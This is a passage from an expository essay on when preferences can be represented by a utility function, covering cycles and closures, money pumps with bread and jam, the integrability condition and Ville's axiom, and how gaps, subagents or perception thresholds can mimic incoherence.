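The resulting ranking is tomato, mushroom, onion, pineapple, anchovy. If we had filled the gaps differently, we could have got mushroom, tomato, anchovy, onion, pineapple. There are seven possible rankings without ties. All seven agree on the comparisons in the closure and on no others, as we would expect from a theorem of Dushnik and Miller. *Compatible extensions and consistent closures* (2017) lists this theorem alongside Szpilrajn's and Suzumura's. The person's answers give no reason to prefer one of the seven rankings to another, so the choice is ours.

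Suzumura's theorem guarantees a ranking but not always a utility function. Lexicographic preferences over divisible goods, for example, rank every option but can't be represented by a utility function. For a finite list, the counting method turns the ranking into utility numbers.

### Three things to ask of a utility function

Whether a list "has a utility function" depends on how closely the numbers must match it. The definition so far requires that x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y), so we can recover every comparison on the list from the numbers.

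We could instead require only that a strictly preferred option gets a higher number and that indifferent options get equal numbers. Options separated by a gap can then have any numbers relative to each other. Economists call such a function a Richter–Peleg representation. The weakest requirement is that the closure has such a function, regardless of how taking the closure changed the original list.

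The table compares the list that contains the cycle, the shorter list that omits the preference for pineapple over mushroom, and the complete ranking we built from the shorter list.

| What the function must do | Complete ranking | Shorter list | List with the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match every comparison in both directions | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Respect strict preferences and indifferences | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
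| Respect those of the closure | Possible | Possible | Possible |

For the shorter list, we can give tomato 5, mushroom 4, onion 3, pineapple 2 and anchovy 1. This respects all four preferences, but it also puts tomato above mushroom, and the person never compared those two. Someone who saw only the numbers couldn't tell that the comparison was missing.

Options with a gap between them can't always be given the same number. The shorter list has gaps between tomato and mushroom and between tomato and anchovy. Equal numbers for both pairs would make mushroom equal to anchovy, but the person strictly prefers mushroom. Gorno and Monteiro use an example of this kind to show that one function may not identify the unbeaten options in every menu. Here, tomato and anchovy are both unbeaten when they are the only two slices on offer, as are tomato and mushroom, but no single function can make both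 pairs tie while ranking mushroom above anchovy.

For the list with the circle, only the closure has a utility function. We can assign 2 to tomato, 1 to each of the three toppings in the circle, and 0 to anchovy. The closure compares every pair, so one topping's number is at least as high as another's exactly when the closure ranks it at least as high.

In the original list, the person strictly prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion. The numbers represent none of these preferences. They would also describe someone who likes the three toppings equally and would happily swap one for another, whereas this person would refuse to swap onion for pineapple.

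On the original list, the function for the closure still never gives a weakly preferred option a lower number. *Partial Representations of Orderings* (Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon, 2024) calls such a function isotonic. This condition is weak, because a function that gives every slice 0 also satisfies it. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 are more informative because they keep tomato above the circle and anchovy below it.

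If a list is coherent, the last two rows of the table describe the same functions. Gorno and Monteiro show that a function respects a coherent list if and only if it respects the list's closure. Taking the closure therefore changes which functions qualify only when the list has a cycle with a strict step. In that case, a function exists only because we have dropped the preferences that ruled it out.

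### How the test can mislead

The test can only find cycles among the comparisons we have. As Benavoli and Azzimonti point out, r options have r(r − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a hundred pizza slices have 4,950, more than most people would compare.

A shorter questionnaire can miss a cycle. Suppose we ask the person with the cycle about five of the ten pairs, chosen at random. We will find the cycle only if all three of its comparisons are among the five, and the chance of that is 1 in 12. So a list that passes the test shows only that a coherent person could have given those answers. A failure is more conclusive, provided the answers are accurate and we marked the strict preferences correctly, because further questions can't remove a cycle.

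If we ask about every pair, we can check three options at a time instead of running Warshall's algorithm. Bossert and Suzumura note that coherence is the same as transitivity once every pair has been compared, and any failure of transitivity involves just three options. If the list is incomplete, this shortcut can miss a cycle. Someone might prefer onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, mushroom to olive and olive to onion without having compared onion with mushroom or pineapple with olive. These four preferences form a cycle, even though no three of the options do.

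Careless answers cause the opposite problem, since they can create a cycle where the underlying preferences have none. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe random utility models, in which a person has a utility function but compares options using a noisy version of it. A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose someone really prefers onion to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom, and has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer to each question, independently of the others. A circle appears in two cases:

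- Only the answer about onion and mushroom is wrong, with probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1%.
- Only the other two answers are wrong, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9%.

A coherent person who answers each question wrongly 10% of the time has a 9% chance of producing a cycle among three toppings. Ten toppings contain 120 different groups of three, so this person would produce about 11 cycles on average. The real number is probably lower, because the more likely way to produce a cycle is to reverse the highest- and lowest-ranked toppings in a group, and people are less likely to mix up options they rank far apart. Still, one cycle in a long questionnaire is weak evidence of incoherent preferences. Avoiding a cycle on just three questions is also weak evidence of coherence, since someone who answers by flipping a coin does so three times out of four.

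The closure makes errors look worse, so the size of a web is a poor guide to the size of the violation. Suppose a person ranks ten toppings and answers 44 of the 45 questions correctly, but accidentally puts the worst topping above the best. A chain now leads from the best topping down through the other eight to the worst and back to the best, so all ten are in one web and the closure's function gives them the same number.

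One check is to ask the questions again. With a 10% error rate, the chance that errors produce the same cycle twice is less than 1%. This assumes that errors in the two rounds are independent, which they won't be if the person remembers and repeats their earlier answers.

Accurate answers about every pair don't determine what the person would pick from a menu of all three toppings. Benavoli and Azzimonti discuss the Chernoff condition, which requires an option chosen from a menu to also be chosen from any smaller part of that menu that includes it. If the person picks onion from the full menu, they should also pick it when only onion and mushroom are available, but they pick mushroom from that pair. Picking pineapple or mushroom from the full menu also violates the condition, since each loses to one of the other toppings. Because every possible pick violates the condition, we can't use the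 condition to predict their choice.

Watching the person choose from the full menu doesn't reveal the cycle either. They might pick onion every time, and nothing would look wrong until someone took pineapple off the menu and they switched to mushroom. The rule behind their pairwise preferences, which is to pick the topping that is better on two of the three features, doesn't predict the choice of onion. It works for any pair, but each topping is best on exactly one feature, so the rule picks nothing when all three are on the menu.

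## Testing exchange rates among three or more goods

Warshall's algorithm needs a finite list of comparisons. Exchange rates give a comparison at every bundle, and if goods are divisible there are too many bundles to list. We could instead check whether the agent ever has two rates for the same pair of goods at the same bundle, like the agent with two prices for an apple. But with three or more goods, an agent can pass this check at every bundle and still be incoherent.

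### Four trades that gain a dollar

Suppose an agent has bread, jam and money. It always values a loaf at $1. It values a jar of jam at $1 plus another $1 for each loaf it has, because jam is better with bread. It swaps jam for bread at the ratio of these two values, so its exchange rates are consistent with each other at every bundle.

The agent starts with $10 and makes four trades at its own prices.

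| Trade | Price | Loaves | Jars | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 | $10 |
| Buy a jar | $1 | 0 | 1 | $9 |
| Buy a loaf | $1 | 1 | 1 | $8 |
| Sell the jar | $2 | 1 | 0 | $10 |
| Sell the loaf | $1 | 0 | 0 | $11 |

The agent was indifferent to every trade but has gained a dollar. Since it strictly prefers $11 to $10, its preferences contain a cycle that includes a strict preference. If it trades around the cycle in the opposite direction, it buys a loaf for $1 and a jar for $2, sells each for $1, and ends with $9.

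With three goods, the bundles that a coherent agent finds equally good usually form a surface rather than a curve. No such surface fits this agent's rates. Suppose it starts with $10 and buys one jar of jam and one loaf of bread, each at a price that leaves it no better or worse off. It has $8 left if it buys the jam first, but only $7 if it buys the bread first. A surface that followed these rates would be like the ramp in a multi-storey car park, where driving once round brings you back to the same spot on a different floor.

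The gain depends on the size of the loop. If the agent buys three jars at $1 each and two loaves at $1 each, then sells the jars at $3 each and the loaves at $1 each, it gains $6. The payments for bread cancel out, and each jar sells for $2 more than it cost because the agent has two loaves when it sells the jars. On a graph with loaves on the horizontal axis and jars on the vertical axis, these trades trace a rectangle 2 wide and 3 high, whose area of 6 equals the gain in dollars.

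The same is true of a loop of any shape. Suppose the agent goes round clockwise and we divide the loop into thin horizontal strips. The agent buys the jam in each strip at the left edge and sells it at the right edge, so its gain on the strip is the width times the height. Its total gain is the sum of these, which is the area of the loop.

A loop can have any area, so the agent can gain or lose any amount of money. It can get from $10 to $1 million by repeating the four trades 999,990 times. It can get as close to having nothing as it likes by going the other way round smaller and smaller loops, though it can never reach nothing without debt. It can also sell whatever bread and jam it has, so chains of equivalent options connect all bundles except the empty one.

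The problem disappears if bread is also better with jam, so that a loaf is worth $1 to the agent plus another $1 for each jar it has. In the original four trades, the agent now buys the loaf for $2, because it already has a jar. It still sells the loaf for $1 at the end, because it no longer has the jar, so it finishes with $10.

With x loaves, y jars and m dollars, these prices give the utility function

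u = m + x + y + xy.

This is the amount of money the agent would have if it sold everything. Selling the loaves first brings in x(1 + y) dollars, and the jars then bring in y dollars. If it sold the jars first, it would get the same total.

### Why it takes a third good

With only apples and money, an agent's exchange rate gives one direction through each bundle. The agent can move either way along the resulting curve, but to get back to the same number of apples, it has to retrace its steps at the same prices. With bread, jam and money, the agent can take more than one route between the same amounts of bread and jam, and the routes can cost different amounts of money.

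Suda (2007), in *Vilfredo Pareto and the Integrability Problem of Demand Functions*, describes this as a difference between two kinds of differential equation. With two goods and smooth exchange rates, the equation for the indifference curve always has a solution, at least near the starting bundle, but with three or more goods it generally has none.

The smoothness condition matters even with two goods. Suppose an agent with a apples and m dollars values an apple at 1 + 2√|a + m − 10| dollars. With 6 apples and $4, its price is $1 an apple. If it buys a seventh apple in tiny portions, it can pay that price throughout, because a + m stays at 10. But its rates also allow a path on which a + m falls below 10, the price climbs steadily from $1 to $3, and the seventh apple costs $2 in total. Two different indifference curves therefore pass through the bundle with 6 apples and $4, even though the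 agent has only one price at each bundle.

This happens because the square root changes infinitely fast at zero. *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization* (Hosoya, 2024) excludes such cases by assuming that rates are locally Lipschitz, which means that in any small region a rate changes by at most some fixed multiple of the distance moved. Under that assumption, different indifference curves for two goods never meet.

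### The symmetry condition

Let p and q be the prices the agent puts on bread and jam. Suppose for now that both prices depend on how much bread and jam it has, but not on how much money it has. Starting from any bundle, the agent buys a small amount h of jam, buys a small amount w of bread, and then sells the jam and the bread.

- The extra bread raises the price of jam by about w × ∂q/∂x, so the agent gains about wh × ∂q/∂x on the jam.
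- The extra jam raises the price of bread by about h × ∂p/∂y, so the agent loses about wh × ∂p/∂y on the bread.

The agent breaks even on every small loop only if

∂q/∂x = ∂p/∂y.

An extra loaf must raise the price of jam by as much as an extra jar raises the price of bread. For the agent with the fixed bread price, an extra loaf raises the price of jam by 1, but an extra jar doesn't change the price of bread. For the repaired agent, both increases are 1. The condition also covers large loops, because we can cut a large loop into small ones, and the trades along their shared edges cancel out.

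If prices also depend on how much money the agent has, we have to allow for what it pays. An extra loaf costs p dollars, so buying one affects the price of jam both by adding bread and by using up money. The condition becomes

∂q/∂x − p × ∂q/∂m = ∂p/∂y − q × ∂p/∂m.

Economists call this the integrability condition. It must hold for every pair of goods other than money, which gives one equation for three goods, three for four and 4,851 for a hundred. Each side of an equation is an entry in the Antonelli matrix, and the condition requires this matrix to be symmetric. With two goods the matrix has only one entry, so it is always symmetric.

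When the condition holds, an integrating factor exists, at least near each bundle. This is a positive number for each bundle that converts the dollar value of a small change into a change in utility. Suppose an agent values a loaf at m/x dollars and a jar at m/y dollars. The dollar value of a small change in its holdings is

(m/x)dx + (m/y)dy + dm.

No function has these three coefficients as its partial derivatives, but multiplying all three by xy gives the partial derivatives of xym, which is a utility function for this agent. The integrating factor xy is the marginal utility of a dollar, and it varies from bundle to bundle. The factor 1/m also works and gives the logarithm of xym. No factor works for the agent with the fixed bread price, because a utility function would have to stay constant through its four trades and yet be higher at $11 than at $10.

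Economists can usually see what people buy but not their exchange rates at every bundle. *The "Integrability Problem"* (Border, 2003) gives the corresponding condition for purchases. Suppose the price of jam rises slightly, and the buyer gets just enough extra income to afford the same bundle as before. Their demand for bread must change by the same amount as their demand for jam would if the price of bread rose equally and they were compensated in the same way. Hurwicz and Uzawa proved in 1971 that this symmetry, with some further conditions on demand, guarantees a utility function that explains the purchases. Their proof uses curves that show how much income would keep the buyer equally well off as prices change. Any two of these curves either coincide or never meet.

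### Reaching every nearby bundle

An agent with bread, jam and money can change its holdings in three independent directions. At its exchange rates, it is indifferent to trading money for bread or money for jam, which accounts for only two of them. If the symmetry condition fails, a small loop of these trades moves the agent in the third direction, changing its money while returning its bread and jam to their original amounts.

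The mathematician Constantin Carathéodory proved a general result of this kind in 1909, in work on thermodynamics. Applied to preferences, it implies that an integrating factor exists if, arbitrarily close to every bundle, there are bundles the agent can't reach by steps to which it is indifferent. Wherever the symmetry condition fails, the agent can reach every nearby bundle by such steps, and the trades can be small. For example, the agent with the fixed bread price can gain one cent by buying and selling only a tenth of a jar and a tenth of a loaf.

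Carathéodory studied which states of a physical system can be reached from one another without exchanging heat. In that setting, temperature supplies the integrating factor, because dividing a small amount of heat by the temperature gives a change in entropy. *An integrability condition with applications to utility theory and thermodynamics* (Hurwicz and Richter, 1979) covers both subjects.

This result makes precise Grace's claim that following an incoherent agent's curves can take it almost anywhere. Her agent needs two prices for the same good, but here one price for each good is enough. However, the result covers only nearby bundles. To reach distant ones, the agent has to make many short moves, and the condition has to fail along the way. If it fails throughout a connected region, all the bundles in that region are in the same web.

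As with the two-price agent, the damage depends on how many utility levels the failure affects. Suppose a loaf is always worth $1, and bread raises the price of jam above $1 only while the agent's total, m + x + y, is between 9 and 11, with the effect fading smoothly to zero at both ends. Then a utility function must assign the same utility to all bundles with totals in that band, but it can still distinguish totals outside it.

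A failure in a thin strip can cut across far more levels, and a test can easily miss it. Suppose bread is always worth $1. Jam is worth $1 if the agent has up to 4 loaves and $1.10 if it has at least 4.1, with the price rising evenly in between. The symmetry condition fails only between 4 and 4.1 loaves, so the agent would pass every test at bundles with fewer than 4 loaves or more than 4.1.

Even so, this agent can start with 4 loaves, buy ten jars for $10, buy a tenth of a loaf for 10 cents, sell the jars for $11 and sell the tenth of a loaf for 10 cents, gaining a dollar. Larger loops gain more, and the agent can do this at any utility level high enough to include the strip. Checking a sample of bundles therefore isn't enough. Hosoya's theorem requires the condition to hold everywhere except on a set of zero volume, and this strip has positive volume.

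### From Antonelli to Georgescu-Roegen

Recovering a utility function from exchange rates or purchases is called the integrability problem. According to HET Website's *Giovanni Battista Antonelli, 1858-1944*, Antonelli, an Italian civil engineer, was probably the first to pose it. His privately circulated 1886 manuscript gave the symmetry conditions, but it remained obscure until Herman Wold and Paul Samuelson revived it in the 1940s.

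In a series of papers in 1892 and 1893, Vilfredo Pareto required the marginal utilities of two goods to be the exact derivatives of a total utility function. Later economists called this a mistake, because with two goods an integrating factor always exists. Suda defends Pareto, who at the time believed that marginal utility was measurable. Measured marginal utilities add up to the same total along every path between two bundles only if they meet Pareto's stricter condition. Later in the same series, Pareto correctly said that two goods need no condition if utility is only ordinal.

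Pareto's *Manuale* of 1906 used indifference curves without dealing properly with three goods. The mathematician Vito Volterra pointed this out in a generally favourable review, *L'economia matematica ed il nuovo manuale del prof. Pareto* (1906). He explained that an expression with two terms always has integrating factors, but one with three or more may have none. He added that Pareto had examined the issue in an earlier paper, with an argument similar to those about closed cycles in the physics of energy, and he wished Pareto had repeated it in the *Manuale*. He also noted that the problem doesn't arise if the value of each good depends only on how much of that good the agent has, because their values can then be added up.

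Pareto replied that without integrability, the pleasure from a set of goods might depend on the order in which someone consumes them. He claimed that if total utility depends on the order and marginal utilities don't, utility is measurable. Scapparone (2009), in *Order of consumption and measurability of utility*, finds that Pareto's 1906 proof is wrong because it implicitly assumes that the order makes no difference, and that his 1909 proof is correct but incomplete. Order of consumption can't explain the dollar gained by trading bread and jam, though, because the agent doesn't eat anything.

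Georgescu-Roegen (1936), in *The Pure Theory of Consumers Behavior*, distinguished indifference surfaces from the surfaces that solve the differential equation and discussed transitivity as a separate condition. He doubted that people satisfy it. According to Oliveira and Portella, he thought people lack the cognitive abilities that transitive choice requires.

### Cycles of improving steps

The symmetry condition compares derivatives, so it is hard to see why an agent should care about it. In 1946, the French mathematician Jean Ville gave an equivalent condition about behaviour, which forbids any closed path along which the agent gets better off at every moment. His paper appeared in English as *The Existence-Conditions of a Total Utility Function* (Ville and Newman, 1951).

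The agent with the fixed bread price violates Ville's condition. If it trades in the order that loses a dollar, but gets a 25-cent discount or bonus on each trade, it strictly prefers every trade.

| Trade | The agent's own price | Actual price | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a loaf | $1 | $0.75 | $9.25 |
| Buy a jar | $2 | $1.75 | $7.50 |
| Sell the loaf | $1 | $1.25 | $8.75 |
| Sell the jar | $1 | $1.25 | $10.00 |

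After four improvements, the agent is back where it started. A coherent agent can't do this, because its utility would have to rise with each improvement and still end at its original level.

Samuelson described a similar loop in 1950, in which a consumer makes three trades without minding any of them and ends up with a scaled-down version of the original bundle. He called such a consumer "easily cheated". He had earlier proposed the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which someone who buys one bundle when they could have afforded another won't buy the other when they could have afforded the first. By 1950 he accepted that this axiom doesn't guarantee integrability. Hendrik Houthakker strengthened it that year to rule out longer cycles of purchases, and the stronger axiom does guarantee integrability. Gardes and Garrouste (2004), in *Houthakker and Ville's contributions to demand theory*,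 point out that Ville had already given a general one-page proof, which economists had largely ignored.

Hurwicz and Richter (1979), in *Ville Axioms and Consumer Theory*, proved that Ville's condition is equivalent to symmetry but doesn't imply even the weak axiom. Hosoya shows why with an example. Suppose someone's exchange rate between apples and pears is the ratio of the amounts they hold, so that whichever fruit they have more of is worth more to them. If they hold *a* apples and *b* pears, the utility function ½(*a*² + *b*²) fits these rates, so the preferences are coherent.

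Suppose apples cost $2, pears cost $1, and this person has $5 to spend. Their exchange rate matches the market prices at 2 apples and 1 pear, so a theory in which people stop trading when the two match would predict that bundle. If the prices were reversed, it would predict 1 apple and 2 pears. Each bundle costs only $4 at the prices that lead to the other, so these purchases would violate the weak axiom. But 2 apples and 1 pear is the worst way to spend the whole $5, with a utility of 2.5 compared with 12.5 for five pears. The preferences contain no cycle, but their indifference curves bow away from the origin, so matching rates don't identify the best purchase.

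The weak axiom doesn't imply Ville's condition either. In 1960, David Gale found an example with three goods that satisfies the weak axiom, and Hosoya shows that it violates Ville's condition.

### Ville's condition and transitivity

Hosoya starts with an agent's exchange rates, assumed to be locally Lipschitz, and uses them to construct a preference between every two bundles. To compare two bundles, we follow the agent's rates from one towards the other, using only mixtures of the two. These mixtures can be treated as combinations of two goods, so there is only one curve to follow. The resulting preferences are complete and continuous, and Hosoya proves that they are transitive exactly when the rates satisfy Ville's condition.

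We can apply this to the agent with the fixed bread price. (Hosoya's theorem assumes that the agent has some of every good, but the construction also works for these bundles.)

1. Compare $10 with one jar and $9. The agent buys jam without any bread, so the jar costs $1 and the bundles are equally good.
2. Compare one jar and $9 with one loaf, one jar and $8. The agent buys a loaf for $1, so these are also equally good.
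3. Compare $10 with one loaf, one jar and $8. The agent now has to buy bread and jam together in equal amounts. The loaf costs $1, but the price of jam rises from $1 to $2 along the way, so the jar costs $1.50. That would leave the agent with $7.50. A loaf, a jar and $8 are therefore strictly better than $10.

The three comparisons form a cycle with one strict step. The agent's exchange rates give only one result for each pair of bundles, but together the three results violate transitivity.

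Hosoya considers an agent that knows its exchange rates only at its current bundle and keeps moving in a direction that looks like an improvement. If the rates satisfy both Ville's condition and a slightly weakened version of the weak axiom, the agent settles on the best affordable bundle whenever it starts close enough to it. If Ville's condition fails, the agent can go round a loop forever, with each step looking like an improvement.

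Hosoya also proves that, with three or more goods, the rates that satisfy Ville's condition are "nowhere dense" among all locally Lipschitz rates, so an arbitrarily small change can make any coherent set of rates incoherent. He concludes that economists make a strong mathematical assumption whenever they model people as maximizing utility.

Coherent agents could still be common, because an agent that chooses by a utility function automatically has symmetric rates, even though rates picked at random are unlikely to be symmetric. But symmetry is hard to test. It is an exact equation, so almost any error in measuring an agent's rates will make them look asymmetric. If we ask the repaired bread-and-jam agent for its prices and one answer is a cent too high, its answers will appear to allow a gain of a cent. A small failure of symmetry is therefore much weaker evidence of incoherence than a gain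 of a dollar on a loaf and a jar.

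## Ruling out other explanations of the same pattern

An agent can look incoherent even if it answers every question accurately. The simplest sign of incoherence is that, to the agent, A seems as good as C and C seems as good as B, but it strictly prefers A to B. An agent that values an apple at both $1 and $2 fits this pattern, with $2 as A, the apple as C and $1 as B.

An agent that seems indifferent between A and C may not rank them equally. Often we know only that it prefers neither to the other, which could also be because it can't rank them or can't tell them apart. It may also have compared A with one thing and B with another, both of which we called C.

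### Gaps mistaken for indifference

Suppose a woman has no preference between $1,000 and her virtue. She also has no preference between $1,500 and her virtue, even though she prefers $1,500 to $1,000 and the larger offer should therefore make her prefer the money. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa described this case in 1974, as Raleigh recounts in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*. De Sousa preferred to say that the options are incomparable.

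Joseph Raz gave a version of the small-improvement argument in 1986, and Ruth Chang has defended it at length. In her example, neither a career as a corporate lawyer nor one as a philosopher is better than the other. An extra $1,000 in salary makes the legal career better than it was, but doesn't necessarily make it better than the philosophy career.

1. The agent prefers neither law nor philosophy to the other.
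2. It prefers law with the raise to law without it.
3. It doesn't prefer law with the raise to philosophy.
4. If it were indifferent between law and philosophy, then by transitivity it would prefer law with the raise to philosophy.
5. This contradicts step 3, so the agent isn't indifferent. It has a preferential gap.

Raleigh points out that if we assume completeness instead of transitivity, step 1 implies that the agent is indifferent between law and philosophy, and steps 2 and 3 then show that its preferences are intransitive. So the same three answers are evidence of a gap if we assume transitivity and of a cycle if we assume completeness, and the argument gives no reason to favor either assumption. We also can't assume that real people have gaps in such cases, because a 2016 study by Messerli and Reuter, which Raleigh cites, suggests that most people would violate transitivity.

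We therefore need to ask the agent a different question. The most direct one is whether each career is at least as good as the other. Someone who is indifferent says yes both times, and someone with a gap in their preferences says no both times.

Trades can also help. Suppose an agent can't settle on a value for an apple, but is sure that it's between $1 and $2. It will buy an apple for $1 or less and sell one for $2 or more, and it will refuse to trade at any price in between. The incoherent agent also has two prices, but the other way round, since it is willing to buy at $2 and sell at $1. (Reluctance to part with what one already owns can also push selling prices above buying prices.)

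An indifferent agent might not bother to swap, so it's best to offer a small bonus. A penny should be enough to make it swap in either direction, whereas someone with a gap between two careers might not switch even for $1,000. But an agent with a gap could also accept swaps on a whim, in which case only its answers can show the gap.

### Two people and a pizza

*Why Not Subagents?* gives an example in which gaps come from a disagreement between John and David, who share a pizza and each assign a utility to every topping.

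| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David swap their pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. They will swap mushroom for pepperoni, because both like pepperoni more. But John likes anchovy least, so he vetoes any swap to it, and David likes it most, so he vetoes any swap away from it. As a pair, they therefore have no preference between anchovy and either of the other two toppings.

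As with the earlier list of pizza slices, we can't treat these gaps as ties. If we did, mushroom and pepperoni would both tie with anchovy, and so with each other, but John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

The post calls this strong incompleteness. It occurs whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. If the agent's strict preferences over finitely many options are transitive, only strong incompleteness can prevent us from treating every lack of preference as a tie.

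Suppose the pattern never occurs, so that an agent with no preference between x and y, and none between y and z, also has none between x and z. We can then sort the options into groups, with no preferences inside a group and a preference between any two options from different groups. The preferences between two groups all go the same way. If x were preferred to y, and some y′ from y's group were preferred to x, then y′ would be preferred to y, but there are no preferences inside a group. We can therefore number the groups from worst to best.

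When strong incompleteness occurs, we can use a set of utility functions instead of one. John and David as a pair weakly prefer one topping to another if both of their utility functions give the first at least as high a number as the second. This correctly ranks eight of the ten pairs of toppings and leaves the other two as gaps. The seven possible rankings of the earlier pizza slices represent that list's closure in the same way.

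No set of utility functions can represent an incoherent agent by this rule, because the rule always produces transitive preferences.

Yet a small change to the decision rule can turn a gap into incoherence. A committee might have one member who values an apple at $1 and another who values it at $2. If both members have to agree to a trade, the committee has a gap between an apple and $1.50. If either member can approve a trade alone, the committee will buy apples at $2 and sell them at $1. Both versions of the committee strictly prefer $2 to $1, and neither strictly prefers an apple to $1.50 or the reverse. We couldn't tell the two versions apart from a record of these strict preferences.

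*Why Not Subagents?* also argues that John and David would gain from a contract that fills their gaps, but they don't contradict themselves by having gaps.

### The argument that there are no gaps

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021), in *Consequences of comparability*, argue that everyone has complete preferences, even irrational people. They start from ordinary language, where if one cheese isn't as good as another, it seems to follow that the other is better. They think the same holds for comparisons in general, including how much someone likes things. They also think that preferring x to y is the same as liking x more than y. If so, someone who prefers neither of two options must like them equally.

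To support the link between preferring and liking, they point out that it sounds contradictory to say that someone likes vanilla more than chocolate but doesn't prefer it. In Irish, Mandarin, Hindi and Finnish, a natural way to say "I prefer tea to coffee" is also to make an explicit comparison, such as "I like tea more than coffee".

On this view, the person choosing a career thinks they have no preference when in fact they don't know what their preference is. At least one of their two reports of no preference must be wrong. If they don't prefer philosophy to law, they like law at least as much as philosophy, and so must prefer law with the raise to philosophy. Donald Regan, whom Raleigh cites, similarly thinks a fully rational person in this position would say only that they were uncertain how the careers compare.

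This explanation is plausible for many apparent gaps, and we can test it by giving the person more time or information. If they then form a preference, or decide the careers are equally good, so any raise would settle the choice, they may not have known what they preferred. But some people might remain stuck even if they knew everything about both careers.

Dorr and colleagues point out that, because "likes more than" is transitive, the same reasoning also implies that nobody can have intransitive preferences, which most people would not accept. If so, the agent with two prices for an apple could not exist. They acknowledge that people can still be disposed to choose in cycles, but doubt that "prefer" ever just means being disposed to choose. Even if they're right about the word, an agent's choices and answers can still contain gaps and cycles, and the tests examine those. Their argument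 is more useful as a warning not to take every report of "no preference" at face value.

### Differences too small to notice

An agent may also have no preference between two options because it can't tell them apart. The standard example comes from Luce's *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956). Someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. We make 401 cups, the first with one cube's worth of sugar and each one after that with a hundredth of a cube more, up to five. The drinker has no preference between any cup and the next, because the difference is too small to taste. If indifference were transitive, they would have no preference between the first cup and the last. According to Suzuki's *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (2010), the economist Armstrong had already argued in 1939 that indifference isn't always transitive.

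We can represent the drinker with a utility function u and a threshold δ. They strictly prefer x to y exactly when

u(x) > u(y) + δ.

Luce allowed the threshold to depend on the level of utility. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, showed that a single fixed threshold is enough when there are finitely many options.

Suppose we number the cups from 0 to 400, give cup i a utility of 400 − i, and set the threshold at 50, which is half a cube of sugar.

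| Cups | Difference in utility | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 30 | 30 | No preference |
| 30 and 60 | 30 | No preference |
| 0 and 60 | 60 | Cup 0 preferred |

This is the same pattern as before, but the drinker's strict preferences are transitive. They prefer cup 0 to cup 60 and cup 60 to cup 120, and the two differences add up to 120, so they also prefer cup 0 to cup 120. Strict preferences can't form a cycle either, because each step to a less preferred cup lowers utility by more than 50. The drinker has no preference between cups 0 and 50, 50 and 100, and so on, and eight such steps lead from the first cup to the last.

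The drinker has no preference between neighbouring cups, but hasn't judged them to be equally good. If we draw arrows only for strict preferences, there is no cycle. If we instead recorded each lack of preference as two weak preferences, Warshall's algorithm would put all 401 cups in one web and the drinker would count as incoherent.

Even when the drinker can't tell two cups apart, we can recover their order by comparing each with other cups. The drinker can't distinguish cup 0 from cup 1, but prefers cup 0 to cup 51 and has no preference between cup 1 and cup 51. *Basic Measurement Theory* therefore counts two options as equivalent only if, whenever the agent is indifferent between one of them and a third option, the agent is also indifferent between the other and that third option. By this standard, no two of the 401 cups are equivalent, and Scott and Suppes use comparisons of this kind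 to recover a complete ranking. Real tasters are less exact, and might notice a difference of 49 on one sip and miss a difference of 51 on the next.

The drinker can still be led into bad trades. Someone could swap cup 0 for cup 50, cup 50 for cup 100, and so on up to cup 400, and the drinker would not object to any single swap. A drinker who compared each new cup with the first one would refuse to go beyond cup 50.

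### When a threshold can't explain the pattern

If we have only three options, a threshold can always explain the pattern, because we can put C halfway between A and B. With more options, a threshold may not be able to explain it. Preferences that satisfy the threshold rule are called a semiorder. Scott and Suppes proved that preferences over finitely many options form a semiorder exactly when the agent never strictly prefers an option to itself and the following two conditions hold for all options.

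- If w ≻ x and x ≻ y, then w ≻ z or z ≻ y.
- If w ≻ x and y ≻ z, then w ≻ z or y ≻ x.

The agent with two prices for an apple violates the condition about w, x and y in a row. It prefers $2 to $1.50 and $1.50 to $1, so under the threshold rule it would have to prefer $2 to the apple or the apple to $1. It has neither preference. The utilities of $1 and $2 are more than two thresholds apart, so the apple's utility can't be within one threshold of both. Poor discrimination could explain this agent's preferences only if there were no amount between $1 and $2 that it could tell apart from both.

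The condition about two separate preferences can distinguish a threshold from a gap. Suppose the person choosing between law and philosophy could get a $1,000 raise in either career, and prefers each career with the raise to the same career without it. Each raise then adds more utility than the threshold. If law has at least as high a utility as philosophy, the person must prefer law with the raise to philosophy without it. If philosophy has the higher utility, they must prefer philosophy with the raise to law without it. If they have no preference in either comparison, a failure to notice small differences can't fully explain the pattern.

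John and David's preferences over the five toppings fit a threshold rule. If we score cheese 0, mushroom 3, anchovy 5, pepperoni 6 and sausage 9, they prefer one topping to another only when it scores more than 2 points higher. From these preferences alone, we couldn't tell whether the choices came from two people with vetoes or one person who can't taste small differences.

We can check this by adding a sixth pizza, a better anchovy pizza that both of them like slightly more than the original. It has utility 3.5 for David and 1.5 for John. As a pair, they prefer it to plain anchovy, and they prefer pepperoni to mushroom. By the threshold rule, they would then have to prefer pepperoni to plain anchovy or the better anchovy to mushroom. But they have neither preference, because David vetoes swapping plain anchovy for pepperoni and John vetoes swapping mushroom for the better anchovy.

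### Options described too coarsely

Some cycles disappear when we describe the options in more detail. Suppose an agent values an apple at $2 before lunch, when it's hungry, and at $1 after lunch. The agent appears to have two prices for the same thing if we call both options "an apple". But there is no cycle if we treat them as separate options, one worth $2 to the agent and the other worth $1.

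*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes a creature that values red balls at 15 blue balls each on Tuesdays and at 10 on other days. The creature isn't incoherent, because it cares what day it is. Preferences can also depend on history. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has spent money to end up where they started, but they may have wanted to see Paris.

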